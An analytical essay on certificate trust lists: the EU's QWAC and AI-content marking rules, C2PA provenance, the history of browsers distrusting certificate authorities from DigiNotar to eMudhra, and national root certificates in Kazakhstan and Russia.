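ESD (2023), which represents the European companies that issue qualified certificates, supported the compromise. It pointed out that Mozilla, with about 3% of the market, was the only browser maker to sign the industry letter, but Firefox's market share does not affect whether the attack would work. Supporters' better argument was that QWACs had existed since 2014 without any sign that governments had used them for surveillance. The researchers replied that browsers had never before been forced to accept the CAs behind them. That reply seems right, because the record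 covers only a period when browser makers could still refuse those CAs.

Dikshit and colleagues (2025) note in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* that some participants called the critics' arguments disinformation. The charge was unfair, since the attack they described follows from the way browsers treat CAs. It was unclear whether the law required browsers to trust QWACs for encryption or only to display the names in them. In *What the QWAC*, the security researcher Scott Helme read a late draft as legally requiring browsers to add government-mandated CAs to their root stores. In *Fragmenting the Web* (2023), the Internet Governance Project questioned whether any new duty was needed, because browser makers and CAs already had exacting rules for issuing and revoking certificates.

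The final regulation, adopted in 2024, kept the duty to recognise QWACs and to display the identity data in a user-friendly way. It also added Article 45a, which lets a browser maker take precautionary measures against particular certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach. The browser maker must notify the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

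A recital in the regulation's explanatory preamble preserves browser makers' freedom to choose how they secure the web, authenticate domains and encrypt traffic. The Commission also stated at adoption that Article 45 does not restrict how browsers set up encrypted connections. Together these gave the researchers much of what they had asked for, though in a weaker form, because courts can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it.

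### Separating the name from the encryption

Feisty Duck's *QWAC Technical Details Emerge* describes two ways for a website to use a QWAC. The QWAC can be the site's ordinary encryption certificate, in which case the CA must meet the browser makers' usual requirements. Or the site can use one certificate for encryption and a QWAC for identity. It then sends the browser a link to a small file, signed with the QWAC's key, that lists the site's approved encryption certificates. The browser can check the connection against its own root store and the organisation's name against the European lists.

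With two certificates, a government that compelled a qualified CA could make a browser display a false name, but it could not decrypt traffic with the false QWAC alone. Browser makers can therefore recognise European identities and still decide which CAs to trust for encryption. Neither route requires them to trust a CA for encryption just because a government has listed it, which removes most of the danger the researchers described.

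### What AI companies have to mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose AI systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems already on the market before that date in August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

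In guidelines issued in July, the European Commission (2026) explains that a mark does not satisfy the law unless there is a means of detecting it. The mark has to show how the content was made, not who made it, and companies do not have to keep a full history of the file. Minor cropping and colour correction are exempt, but removing a person from a picture in a way that changes its meaning is not.

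Independent experts wrote a code of practice with more detailed rules. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies that don't sign must show that they comply by other, equally adequate means (the Commission's page on its guidelines), so the code sets the standard for them too.

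 By the end of July about 190 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026), including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires two layers of marking for most content. The first is metadata that records whether AI generated or altered the content. This metadata "will be digitally signed and time-stamped" where the system has access to the time. The second is "an imperceptible watermark". Text outside a file, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) needs neither.

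### Who holds the keys under the code

The code's rules for AI companies mention "signing certificates" and tell companies to keep the matching keys confidential, but they do not specify who should issue the certificates.

| Possible element | Treatment in the code's rules for AI companies |
|---|---|
| C2PA | Not named, though companies must use established standards for metadata |
| Trust list | Not named |
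| Shared detector | One of several permitted ways to make watermark detection interoperable |
| Qualified seal | Not named |

IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, concludes that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's criteria for signed metadata. This is correct among the systems described so far, because Apple's Reference Image certifies photographs rather than AI output, and China's label has no field for the time, even if a company signs it. But the code leaves open whether the certificate must come from a CA on C2PA's list, so European law, like Californian law, creates demand for signatures without specifying which CAs may issue the certificates.

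The code also makes an exception to key protection where keys can't be handled securely, for example when a model runs on the user's own computer. If such a model came with a signing key, its users could extract the key and sign a real photograph as AI-made. The signature would verify, and nothing in it would show that the photograph was real.

For watermarks, signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They can adopt a common method for sending queries to the right detector, or add a publicly readable "signpost" to the content that indicates which detector to use. A consortium of signatories can also build a shared detector, which must be open to other signatories, or they can find a comparable alternative. With a shared detector, viewers would not have to try each company's detector, but they would still have to trust whoever ran the shared one.

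The Commission prefers detectors that anyone can run locally, including on isolated networks. These would help a government that doesn't want to send sensitive pictures to Google. But for now, the code also lets companies offer detection as a cloud service, which is harder to attack than a detector anyone can copy.

Two other provisions give outsiders some protection. Users can download a signed detection result that includes a hash of the file and a timestamp. If a company under government orders gave contradictory answers about the same file, users could expose it by comparing the signed results, but this would not reveal a lie the company told consistently. European market regulators can also request access to a signatory's marking and detection systems when they need it for their work, which could let them test a foreign company's detector themselves. Access to the marking system might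 also let a dishonest official put an AI mark on a genuine photograph, and the code's confidentiality rules address that danger only indirectly.

### Sealing a manifest

*C2PA and eIDAS 2.0*, by Wagenpfeil, Kolenda and colleagues, proposes combining the two systems for use in court. The C2PA manifest would record how a file was made and edited, while a qualified signature or seal would identify the person or organisation behind it. In one example, an investigator photographs a crime scene with a phone and signs the pictures through the EU's digital identity wallet, an app for storing official credentials. The investigator can also attach proof of being a police officer.

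Their design, published in July 2026, gives a verified C2PA or eIDAS credential a confidence score of 1 and a failed one 0. This is too crude, because the false Nikon pictures would have scored 1 until the revocation, and perhaps afterwards in software that didn't check for it.

A qualified certificate could replace the camera's C2PA certificate. C2PA describes a trusted signer as one associated with "a known trust list", which seems broad enough to include a European list. But the only roots that general-purpose validators must include are the coalition's own, so a manifest signed with a certificate from a European CA that the coalition hasn't listed could be Valid without automatically being Trusted.

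The European CA could apply to join C2PA's list. It would then have to follow C2PA's rules, under which certificates identify approved products, whereas a qualified seal certificate identifies an organisation. The camera would also need a recognised secure device for creating seals, or a connection to a remote service that had one. A photographer working offline could not use the remote service at the moment of capture.

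Keeping the camera's C2PA signature and adding the seal separately would be simpler, just as a website can have one certificate for encryption and another for its name. A validator could then report that a listed CA had certified the camera and a German CA had certified the newspaper. IPTC already reads the code as encouraging publishers to put their own information in a separate part of the manifest. An ordinary C2PA validator would still assess the camera's signature as before, but it would need extra software to check the seal against the European lists and display the result.

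### A root outside American control

If state B, the target of the forged picture of the burned village, belongs to the EU, it already has a supervisor, a trusted list and probably some qualified CAs. It lacks widely used validators that check the list when someone opens a photograph. Wagenpfeil and colleagues report that Microsoft and Adobe already support qualified signatures and seals in business software, so American companies can evidently work with the European system when customers want it.

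The EU could also require validators to recognise qualified seals, as it required browsers to recognise QWACs. Neither Article 50 nor the code requires this. The Commission comes closest in a footnote to its July guidelines, where it suggests that AI agents could use credentials from the identity wallet to prove what they are. Those credentials would identify an agent in a conversation rather than the origin of a picture.

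The EU's trusted lists would need much more work before they could replace C2PA's. National supervisors check whether a CA identifies its customers properly and protects its systems, but not whether a camera signs only what its sensor captured. The EU would have to set up its own programme for approving cameras and AI generators, or keep relying on C2PA's.

European supervision does not guarantee European ownership. Wagenpfeil's team lists Entrust, which has an American parent company, and D-Trust, which belongs to the German state printing company Bundesdruckerei, among the qualified providers. An American order to Entrust's parent might affect Entrust's European business. D-Trust avoids that problem, but a government that distrusts Germany would hardly see a CA owned by the German state as neutral.

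Within the EU, the hardest case is a forgery certified by a certificate authority (CA) in another member state. If that state's government ordered the CA to issue a false seal certificate in a newspaper's name, courts across the EU would start by presuming that the newspaper had sealed the forgery. The newspaper could present evidence against that presumption, but the newspaper's own country could not remove the CA from the other country's trusted list. It would have to ask the other country's supervisor, which might answer to the government that gave the order.

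The European lists could therefore free member states from relying on an American-led coalition, as long as they still trust one another's supervisors. The EU can also recognise providers from other countries, which would let friendly neighbours take part. A hostile government would gain much less, since it would depend on certificate authorities supervised by 27 foreign governments instead of on American companies.

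## How browsers removed certificate authorities, from DigiNotar to Entrust

The critics of Article 45 wanted browser makers to stay free to remove certificate authorities (CAs). Since 2011, browser makers have repeatedly removed CAs run by companies and state bodies in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and the United States. These removals are the best evidence of how a trust list works under political strain.

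### Four root stores

On the web, a trust list is called a root store. Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft, all American organisations, run the most important ones. Each decides alone which CAs its software accepts. In 2014, for example, false certificates issued under the Indian government's root worked in most Windows programs but not in Firefox, because Microsoft's store included that root and Firefox's did not (The Register, 2014).

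A CA that wants to join a root store has to pass regular outside audits. Several stores share a database of CAs, where a new root goes through a six-week public discussion, according to *Updates to the CCADB Root Inclusion Public Discussion Process* (Wilson, 2026). CAs and browser makers vote on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, but the Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* (2026) become mandatory only when software makers adopt and enforce them. Mozilla's policy allows it to remove a certificate "at any time and for any reason".

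The stores also expect CAs to report their own mistakes in public, even small ones. Let's Encrypt, an American non-profit CA, filed an incident report in August, *2026.08.10 CPS missing root program attestation* (2026), because it had missed a deadline for adding a statement of compliance to one of its documents. Over the years these reports form a record of each CA's mistakes, and Google in particular has relied on such records to justify removals.

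Companies and users can override a browser's root store on their own machines. Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how Chrome on Windows applies locally added roots and local blocks. Governments that build their own roots depend on this option.

### DigiNotar and CNNIC

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA whose customers included the Dutch government. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue at least 531 false certificates, including one that covered every Google site. The security firm Fox-IT later found that users at about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate. Somebody had been intercepting Iranians' connections to Google, probably to read their email.

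DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July but did not tell the browser makers, who learned of the false certificate in late August, after a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning in Chrome. They began blocking DigiNotar within days. Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for the Dutch state, at the state's request, but dropped the exemption when the government lost confidence in the company. Microsoft delayed its final update in the Netherlands by a week so that Dutch agencies could replace their certificates. The Dutch government thus got a short delay, but DigiNotar was still blocked and was bankrupt before the end of September.

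Browsers removed the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) as a trusted certificate authority in 2015. CNNIC answers to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that now writes the country's AI labelling rules. That March, it gave an Egyptian company, MCS Holdings, an intermediate certificate, which lets the holder issue further certificates. The certificate did not limit MCS to its own domains. MCS put the key in a firewall that intercepted its users' encrypted traffic, and the firewall began issuing certificates for Google's domains.

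Google discovered the false certificates on 20 March. CNNIC replied that MCS had agreed by contract to issue certificates only for domains it had registered. Langley (2015), in *Maintaining digital certificate security*, accepted this explanation as consistent with the facts but objected that CNNIC had delegated its authority to a company unfit to hold it. On 1 April, after a joint investigation with CNNIC, Google announced that it would remove CNNIC's root certificates. Neither Google nor CNNIC believed that anyone had used the false certificates outside MCS's test network.

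Mozilla followed a day later. It gave its reasons in *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015). CNNIC's published rules did not provide for giving intermediate certificates to outsiders, and it had neither disclosed nor audited this one. It had also confirmed to Mozilla more than once that it knew interception was forbidden. CNNIC argued that the certificate was only for a 23-day test and that its contract with MCS was sufficient protection. That defence is weak, because the contract could not protect anyone whose traffic passed through the firewall.

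CNNIC's *Declaration* (2015) called Google's decision "unacceptable and unintelligible" and urged the company to consider users' rights and interests, but did not rebut the facts. Many Chinese technologists sided with the browser makers, according to Global Voices' *In Conflict with China's Internet Security Regulator, Chinese Techies Side with Google* (2015), and most of the comments under Mozilla's announcement congratulated it. But people who comment on a Mozilla blog are hardly typical of Chinese opinion. GreatFire's *CNNIC censors news about their own statement* documents that censors deleted most reports of the affair, which also made a wider debate inside China difficult.

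One commenter who identified himself as Chinese accused Mozilla of a double standard. He cited American surveillance and asked why Firefox still trusted CAs in the United States.

### Backdating and Certificate Transparency

Mozilla decided that Firefox would reject only CNNIC certificates dated 1 April 2015 or later. Existing certificates would still work, which spared websites that had done nothing wrong. But Mozilla acknowledged in *Distrusting New CNNIC Certificates* that CNNIC could backdate new certificates, because it set the dates itself. Mozilla therefore asked CNNIC for a list of every valid certificate, which it would publish so that anyone could spot a backdated certificate that was missing from it.

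The next large case, involving the Chinese CA WoSign, showed that the worry was justified. The industry had forbidden CAs to issue website certificates with the ageing SHA-1 hash function after the end of 2015. WoSign issued some in January 2016 and backdated them to December 2015. It had also bought StartCom, an Israeli CA, without telling Mozilla, and denied the purchase when asked. A separate fault at WoSign had let a customer who controlled only a subdomain of GitHub, the software-hosting site, get a certificate for the main domain. Mozilla and Google stopped accepting certificates that either CA issued after 21 October 2016.

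WoSign's majority owner, the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, makes its own browser. The PKI Consortium's *List of Trust Lists* includes a separate root store for that browser, so Chinese users have at least one alternative to the American stores.

Certificate Transparency gives browsers a date that the CA does not control. Google engineers proposed it after the DigiNotar attack, and it works like this:

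1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a draft to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a dated promise to publish the entry, usually within a day.
3. The CA puts the SCTs into the finished certificate, and the browser rejects a certificate that has too few.
4. Website owners and researchers search the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued.

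A log operator could delete or alter entries, so the log is structured to expose changes. The operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single top hash remains. Changing any entry changes the top hash, so it no longer matches the copy that outsiders have saved. To prove that a certificate is among *n* entries, the operator needs to supply only about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 30 for a billion certificates. Chrome has required signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) for all new certificates since the end of April 2018.

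Audits had provided much weaker evidence. Mozilla calculated that an auditor who sampled 3% of CNNIC's certificates would quite possibly have missed the one issued to MCS, which was due to expire after 23 days. Logs let anyone examine every certificate that browsers will accept.

The American company Symantec was the first authority whose failures were exposed by the public logs. In September 2015 Google found from the logs that Symantec's staff had issued a test certificate for google.com without permission. In January 2017 an outside researcher, Andrew Ayer, found more unauthorised certificates by searching the logs. Symantec acknowledged 127 doubtful certificates, while Google counted at least 30,000 that partner companies had issued under poor supervision. Symantec called Google's statements exaggerated, and the two numbers do measure different things, but Symantec could not deny the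 underlying failures because the record was public.

Google's final timetable of September 2017 set 1 December as the date from which Chrome would reject new certificates issued by Symantec's old systems. Chrome then rejected the existing ones in two stages, in April and October 2018. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert for about $950 million. Two years earlier, Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates, so even a dominant American CA could lose browser trust.

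### From Entrust to eMudhra

In 2024, Google acted against Entrust, another American company, because of six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. It no longer needed a false certificate to justify a removal. Google announced the decision on 27 June, and Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates after 11 November. Dickson (2024), in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, called the decision reasonable given the harm a public CA could do, and left open the possibility of Entrust's return. Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo, early in 2025.

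Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary followed. Google (2025) cited a "pattern of compliance failures" and a lack of measurable progress, and gave them two months' notice. Chrome would still accept certificates with a signed certificate timestamp from 31 July 2025 or earlier. Google did not list the incidents in its announcement, but they were in the public files. Netlock, for instance, had failed to disclose an intermediate certificate for more than a year.

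Some recent removals involve no misconduct. Chrome dropped three DigiCert roots in July 2026 because its rules call for roots that serve only websites. DigiCert told customers in *Google Chrome Root Removal* that certificates for signing software would be unaffected. The same rule also applied to the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional, whose root covered timestamps and personal certificates as well as websites. In *Chrome Root Progam Policy* (2026), Firmaprofesional admits that it did not answer three messages from Google about its rules and plans. The company accepted a cut-off of 30 September 2026 and moved its website certificates to DigiCert's platform.

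The case of eMudhra, India's largest digital certificate company, was far more serious. On 17 October 2026 a researcher showed that anyone could calculate the secret keys of eight of its intermediate certificates, because the company had generated the keys with almost no randomness. An attacker with those keys could impersonate any website. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th.

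Attackers could have calculated the keys from April 2025 onward. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) reports no entries in the logs for the affected intermediates in that period, so attackers could not have used the keys against browsers that require log entries. The page also warns that much other software ignores the logs, and nobody knows whether attackers targeted that software.

India's own cybersecurity agency warned of the compromise on 21 October, as Kumar (2026) reported in *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*, so it is hard to present the blocking as an American attack on an Indian company. The next day eMudhra (2026) announced that it was withdrawing from the global website-certificate business. Google then restricted the company's other root. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root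 Store* explains that Google did so because eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the known weak keys.

The affected customers included American universities. Their certificate service, InCommon, switched to SSL.com and asked them to replace their certificates by 16 November, according to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026). Like Firmaprofesional's move to DigiCert, the switch shifted business to an American CA that is also on C2PA's trust list.

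### Removal on suspicion

Logs record the certificates a CA has issued, so they are much less useful when people fear what it might issue later. That was the concern with DarkMatter, a security company in the United Arab Emirates that applied to join Mozilla's root store. In January 2019 Reuters reported that former American intelligence operatives had helped the UAE hack journalists and activists, and that DarkMatter had taken over the operation.

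Nobody found a DarkMatter certificate used for interception. The company's critics found that its serial numbers contained 63 random bits where the rules required 64, but Google, Apple and GoDaddy had made the same mistake and remained trusted. DarkMatter's chief executive denied the surveillance reports and complained of bias. In July 2019 Mozilla refused the company's application and blocked the intermediate certificates it already held through another CA. Mozilla acknowledged solid arguments on both sides but gave priority to the risk to users.

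In 2022 Mozilla treated TrustCor, a CA registered in Panama, in much the same way. Researchers and *The Washington Post* had found that TrustCor shared corporate officers with a spyware maker linked to Packet Forensics, the Arizona company whose interception devices had alarmed Soghoian and Stamm. TrustCor denied wrongdoing, and again there was no proof of a false certificate. Mozilla stopped accepting new TrustCor certificates from 30 November.

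These two decisions are defensible, since a CA that waits until it matters to misuse its position will have a clean record until then. They also give the most support to governments that regard the root stores as political, because the decisive evidence was press reports about the companies' associates.

### Were the root stores biased?

Browsers were accused of bias before most of these cases. In April 2015 WoSign's Richard Wang agreed with a commentator that browsers should treat Western and Chinese CAs alike. Wang (2015) wrote in *FW*, an exchange on the CA/Browser Forum's mailing list, that Comodo and TurkTrust had also issued false Google certificates and kept their roots. Ryan Sleevi of Google answered that nationality played no part in such decisions and referred him to Mozilla's analysis, which Wang read and called clear.

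The table gives the notice between the final announcement and the date from which Chrome or Firefox refused new certificates.

| CA and home | Offence or concern | Notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, Netherlands (2011) | Concealed a break-in that led to attacks on Iranians | None | Old certificates failed too; bankruptcy |
| Trustwave, United States (2012) | Knowingly sold certificates for interception | Not removed | Mozilla blocked two certificates |
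| ANSSI, French government (2013) | Part of the state intercepted traffic | Not removed | Mozilla limited it to French domains |
| CNNIC, China (2015) | Unrestricted intermediate used for interception | None | Old certificates accepted for a time; invited to reapply |
| WoSign and StartCom, China and Israel (2016) | Backdating and a concealed purchase | None | Old certificates phased out |
| Symantec, United States (2017) | Years of poor supervision | 11 weeks | Old certificates phased out; business sold |
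| DarkMatter, UAE (2019) | Reported surveillance work | None | Application refused; intermediates blocked |
| TrustCor, Panama (2022) | Links to a spyware maker | None | Old certificates accepted |
| Entrust, United States (2024) | Repeated compliance failures | 4½ months | Old certificates accepted; business sold |
| Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan, and Netlock, Hungary (2025) | Repeated compliance failures | 2 months | Old certificates accepted |
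| Firmaprofesional, Spain (2026) | Root served several purposes | 82 days | Old certificates accepted |
| eMudhra, India (2026) | Keys that anyone could calculate | Hours, for the weak keys | Left the business |

How browsers treated a CA depended mostly on what it had done wrong. CAs that deceived the root stores or exposed users to interception got no notice, while those with poor paperwork got months of notice. DigiNotar, a Dutch company, fared worse than the Chinese CAs. Symantec's customers eventually lost their existing certificates, while CNNIC's could keep theirs for a while.

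Trustwave is an awkward American comparison because it deliberately sold interception certificates and kept its root. Mozilla replied that it had used that case to warn every CA in 2012, and that CNNIC had acknowledged the warning. That is a fair reason to treat later offenders more harshly, but ANSSI also broke the rule after the warning, and Mozilla let the French agency continue under .fr and the domains of France's overseas territories. It could have confined CNNIC to .cn. Mozilla pointed out that CNNIC had given the certificate to a separate company, whereas ANSSI's had stayed within one organisation, and that CNNIC had broken its own published rules. These differences justify some extra severity, but it is less clear than Sleevi's answer suggests that they justify full removal. A Chinese official could reasonably feel that the French state got the benefit of the doubt.

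A CA's size also affects how quickly browsers can remove it. Google had to move slowly against Symantec because refusing its certificates overnight would have broken a large part of the web, whereas CNNIC was small enough to cut off at once. Any large CA would have this advantage, whatever its nationality, but the largest are mostly American.

On this evidence, the stores have mostly judged conduct, and since 2018 they have usually been able to cite public records of it. A government that distrusts the United States still has a legitimate complaint about who judges. All four stores are subject to American law, and none of them removed American CAs after the 2013 disclosures about the National Security Agency. Neither those disclosures nor the reports about DarkMatter showed that a CA had issued false certificates for its government.

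### A photograph cannot be reissued

When a root store removes a CA, websites buy new certificates elsewhere. The change takes minutes for a well-run site and a few weeks for a large organisation. Old certificates soon expire anyway, because their maximum lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in March 2029. Mozilla also withdraws website trust from root keys more than 15 years old, as described in its *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*. None of this harms a website that keeps its certificates up to date.

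A photographer cannot re-sign a picture as of the moment she took it, because a new signature in 2045 would prove only that the file existed in 2045. A provenance list therefore has to keep the roots of defunct and distrusted CAs for decades, with dates attached, so that validators can still check old work.

The browsers' dating rule also needs changing, so that a validator goes by the photograph's timestamp rather than the certificate's issue date. Chrome accepts a certificate issued before the cut-off until it expires. If a validator did the same, a camera certified the day before the cut-off could go on signing forgeries for months or years.

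Suppose a CA in state A certified cameras that took a million authentic photographs, at a steady rate, from 2027 through 2029. In January 2030, state A's government orders the CA to certify false cameras. Investigators expose the scheme in March, and the trust list's maintainer sets an end date of 1 January 2030 for the CA.

If every photograph has a timestamp from an authority the viewer trusts, all million remain Trusted and the forgeries fail. If none has a timestamp, all million fail. The cameras did record the time, but a forger can write any time he likes, so the validator cannot separate an honest picture from 2028 from a forgery made in 2030. A more realistic archive would be mixed:

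| Photographs | Number | Result after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp from an authority in a neutral country | 700,000 | Remain Trusted |
| Timestamp from an authority in A | 200,000 | Depends on whether the viewer's list still accepts that authority |
| No timestamp, because the camera was offline | 100,000 | Fail |

These results depend on the maintainer using an end date. If it deleted the root instead, as browsers eventually do, even the 700,000 would lose their Trusted grade.

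The maintainer also has to know when the problem began. eMudhra's weak keys went undiscovered for 18 months. If the same happened here, the maintainer would have to move the end date back 18 months, to the middle of the three-year period, and half of the 700,000 would fail as well. A public log of camera certificates could prevent those failures if outsiders had stolen or calculated the CA's key, because the validator could accept the cameras logged before the weakness arose and reject the rest. The log would help less against a compelled CA, which could log false cameras alongside real ones, although a camera maker watching the log might notice a product it had never made.

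With advance notice, an archive could timestamp the 100,000 offline pictures before the end date, as long as the cameras' certificates were still valid. Firmaprofesional had 82 days' notice, and Entrust had four and a half months. After a forgery, the end date must be in the past, so any new timestamp would come too late.

This gives the maintainer a power that browser makers hardly have. If A's soldiers fired on a crowd in June 2029, timestamped photographs of the shooting would stay Trusted if the maintainer set the end date at 1 January 2030, but not if it chose 1 June 2029. Either date could look like reasonable caution to someone who did not know when the CA was first compromised, and A's government would have a strong reason to argue for the earlier one.

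## National root certificates in Kazakhstan, Russia and India

Browser makers decide which roots come with their software, but a government can ask its residents to install another, or pay for a browser that includes it. Kazakhstan, Russia and India have each created a root that the main browsers do not accept. Once a browser trusts such a root, the government can usually certify any website in the world, whatever its reason for creating the root.

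### Kazakhstan's interception system

In November 2015 Kazakhstan amended its communications law to require a "national security certificate" for international internet traffic, so that the government could decrypt it. Kazakhtelecom, the largest internet provider, announced that it would comply, but the government dropped the plan after several organisations sued. The government also asked Mozilla to add its root certificate to Firefox. Mozilla refused because the audit reports were incomplete and it feared the certificate would be used to intercept traffic.

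The government tried again on 17 July 2019. Internet providers told their subscribers to install a state root, the Qaznet Trust Network, on every phone and computer. Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan*, worked out what happened next:

1. A user's browser asked for a site such as facebook.com. The request contained the site's name in unencrypted text.
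2. Equipment in Kazakhtelecom's network recognised the name, stopped the connection and fetched the real server's certificate.
3. The equipment made a copy with the same names but a different public key, signed it under the Qaznet root and sent it to the browser.
4. If the user had installed the root, the browser showed the usual lock icon. The equipment could then read everything that passed between the user and the site.

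Installing the root was optional, but users who didn't install it lost access to most of the targeted sites. Those sites are set up so that browsers reject any untrusted certificate and don't let users click past the warning.

The researchers wanted to test from abroad to avoid putting anyone in Kazakhstan at risk. They found that the equipment reacted to a targeted name whichever way the connection was going, so they could connect from North America to an unrelated web server in Kazakhstan, ask it for facebook.com, and see whether a Qaznet certificate came back.

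On 22 July they tried this with 6,736 servers. Of these, 459 (about 7%) returned a false certificate when contacted from North America, and 1,598 (24%) did when contacted from a rented server inside the country. These percentages are shares of test connections, not of the population's traffic. The researchers asked some of the targeted services how many users were affected, but none could share data.

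The researchers also tested the 10,000 most popular domains, and 37 triggered interception. Google owned 20, Facebook seven and the Russian company Mail.Ru seven. Twitter was among the other three. The researchers thought the likely purpose was surveillance. This is much more convincing than the internet providers' claim that the certificate would protect people from fraud, hacking and illegal content, because none of the 37 domains belonged to a bank and most were for messaging, social media or video.

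The system ran on and off for 21 days, until 7 August. According to EFF, officials called it a successful pilot that they might repeat. On 21 August, Google and Mozilla blocked the Qaznet root even for people who had installed it, and Apple blocked it too. This went further than leaving a root off the list, because it overrode the user's choice. Browser makers can't forbid added roots, since many companies' security products depend on them. Certificate Transparency would not have prevented the attack, because browsers do not require log entries for roots that users add themselves.

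Blocking one certificate does not stop a government from making another. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2020* (2020) warned that the legal basis for Kazakhstan's programme was still in place. That December, internet providers told people in the capital to install a new root for what officials called a cybersecurity exercise, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla blocked it within two weeks. *Kazakhstan*, a 2024 report by the censorship measurement project OONI, describes further interception attacks.

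### Why foreign CAs left Russia

Russia created its root because foreign certificate authorities (CAs) were leaving. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, DigiCert revoked a certificate belonging to VTB, a large Russian bank under US sanctions. In March the Ministry of Digital Development announced a state CA.

*Where .ru?* (Jonker, Akiwate and colleagues, 2022) tracked certificates for Russian domains through the first months of the war in Ukraine. Six of the ten largest issuers stopped issuing them. DigiCert also revoked all 308 of its certificates for sanctioned domains, and Sectigo revoked all 164 of its own. Let's Encrypt revoked about 1% of its certificates for such domains, and GlobalSign under 3%.

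DigiCert (2022) gave two legal grounds. It could not do certain business with parties on government sanctions lists, and the United States and others had tightened export controls on products and software for Russia and Belarus. Such export controls can affect a whole country, not just named parties. In April the US Treasury issued a licence for a range of internet services in Russia, but Jonker et al. saw no clear change in how CAs behaved, so the licence evidently did not persuade those that had already left to return.

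Most Russian sites could carry on because Let's Encrypt kept issuing them certificates. Its share of new certificates for Russian domains rose from 92% before the invasion to 99% after sanctions took effect. The researchers called certificates Russia's one area of significant exposure, since a single organisation subject to American law now supplied them to nearly all its websites.

A larger wave of revocations began on 13 June 2026. GlobalSign, which is registered in Belgium and has a Japanese owner, had become a main supplier of certificates to Russian companies. It first revoked extended validation certificates, for which the CA checks a company's legal identity as well as its control of the domain. GlobalSign said that new CA/Browser Forum rules, in force since 4 May, barred it from issuing these certificates to companies on sanctions lists.

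The Russian technology site OpenNet disputed this explanation, according to ServerNews' *Удостоверяющий центр GlobalSign начал отзыв EV-сертификатов у российских компаний, находящихся под санкциями* (2026). OpenNet said the requirement dated from 2022 and suggested that GlobalSign had relied on a legal exception for services that protect the internet as a whole, until its lawyers or regulators decided that selling certificates was ordinary commercial IT work.

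Events in Greece support OpenNet's view that sanctions law was the real cause. Several Russian banks had moved from GlobalSign to HARICA, a Greek academic CA. HARICA at first refused to revoke their certificates, according to Mediazona's *HTTPState* (2026). It argued that they identified only a domain, and that it was not "the competent authority to make these legal attributions". On 27 July Greece's eIDAS supervisor appeared to confirm that HARICA had revoked them, and referred the case to the national sanctions unit. EU sanctions can explain these revocations, but a rule about extended validation cannot, because the certificates did not name a company.

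The banks then moved to TrustAsia, a Chinese CA. On 31 July seven of them, including Sber and VTB, were still using its certificates, but by 3 August their websites had switched to certificates from the Russian state.

Antipov (2026), in *HTTPS с геополитическим привкусом. Российским сайтам снова показывают красную карточку*, gives a Russian technical centre's count of foreign CAs' revocations between 5 June and 15 September:

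| CA | Home | Certificates revoked at Russian organisations |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalSign | Belgium, Japanese-owned | 4,787 |
| Actalis | Italy | 884 |
| HARICA | Greece | 614 |
| TrustAsia | China | 538 |
| Five others | | 313 |

TrustAsia's place in the table is surprising because China has not joined the Western sanctions. The count does not include reasons for the revocations, some of which may have been routine. But a Chinese CA has to satisfy American browser makers for its certificates to work in Chrome and Safari, so it may not be much safer for a sanctioned customer than a European CA.

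Kommersant's *У российских сайтов вновь начали отзывать сертификаты безопасности* (2026) reports that by mid-November the total had reached about 11,000 certificates at 1,300 organisations, and that GlobalSign had announced another wave of revocations. Antipov notes that some affected organisations were not on any sanctions list. CNews' *У «дочек» российских компаний в СНГ массово отзывают SSL-сертификаты* (2026) reports that the revocations had also reached Russian companies' branches in other former Soviet states.

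### Who accepts the Russian root

Böck's *Russia creates certificate authority in response to sanctions* reports that the Russian browsers Yandex Browser and Atom accept the state root. Chrome, Safari, Edge and Firefox do not. Meduza's *‘It’s safe, and it won’t affect your device’* (2026) reports that the ministry therefore urges users of foreign browsers to install the root themselves and assures them that this is safe.

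In 2022 Russia's state CA did not enter its certificates in the Certificate Transparency logs, but it has its own public list. Yandex's *How to check for SSL/TLS site certificates* explains that this list, on the government services portal Gosuslugi, names every site with a state certificate. This is weaker protection because the state runs the list and Chrome does not check it, so an agency could obtain a false certificate for Gmail and leave it off.

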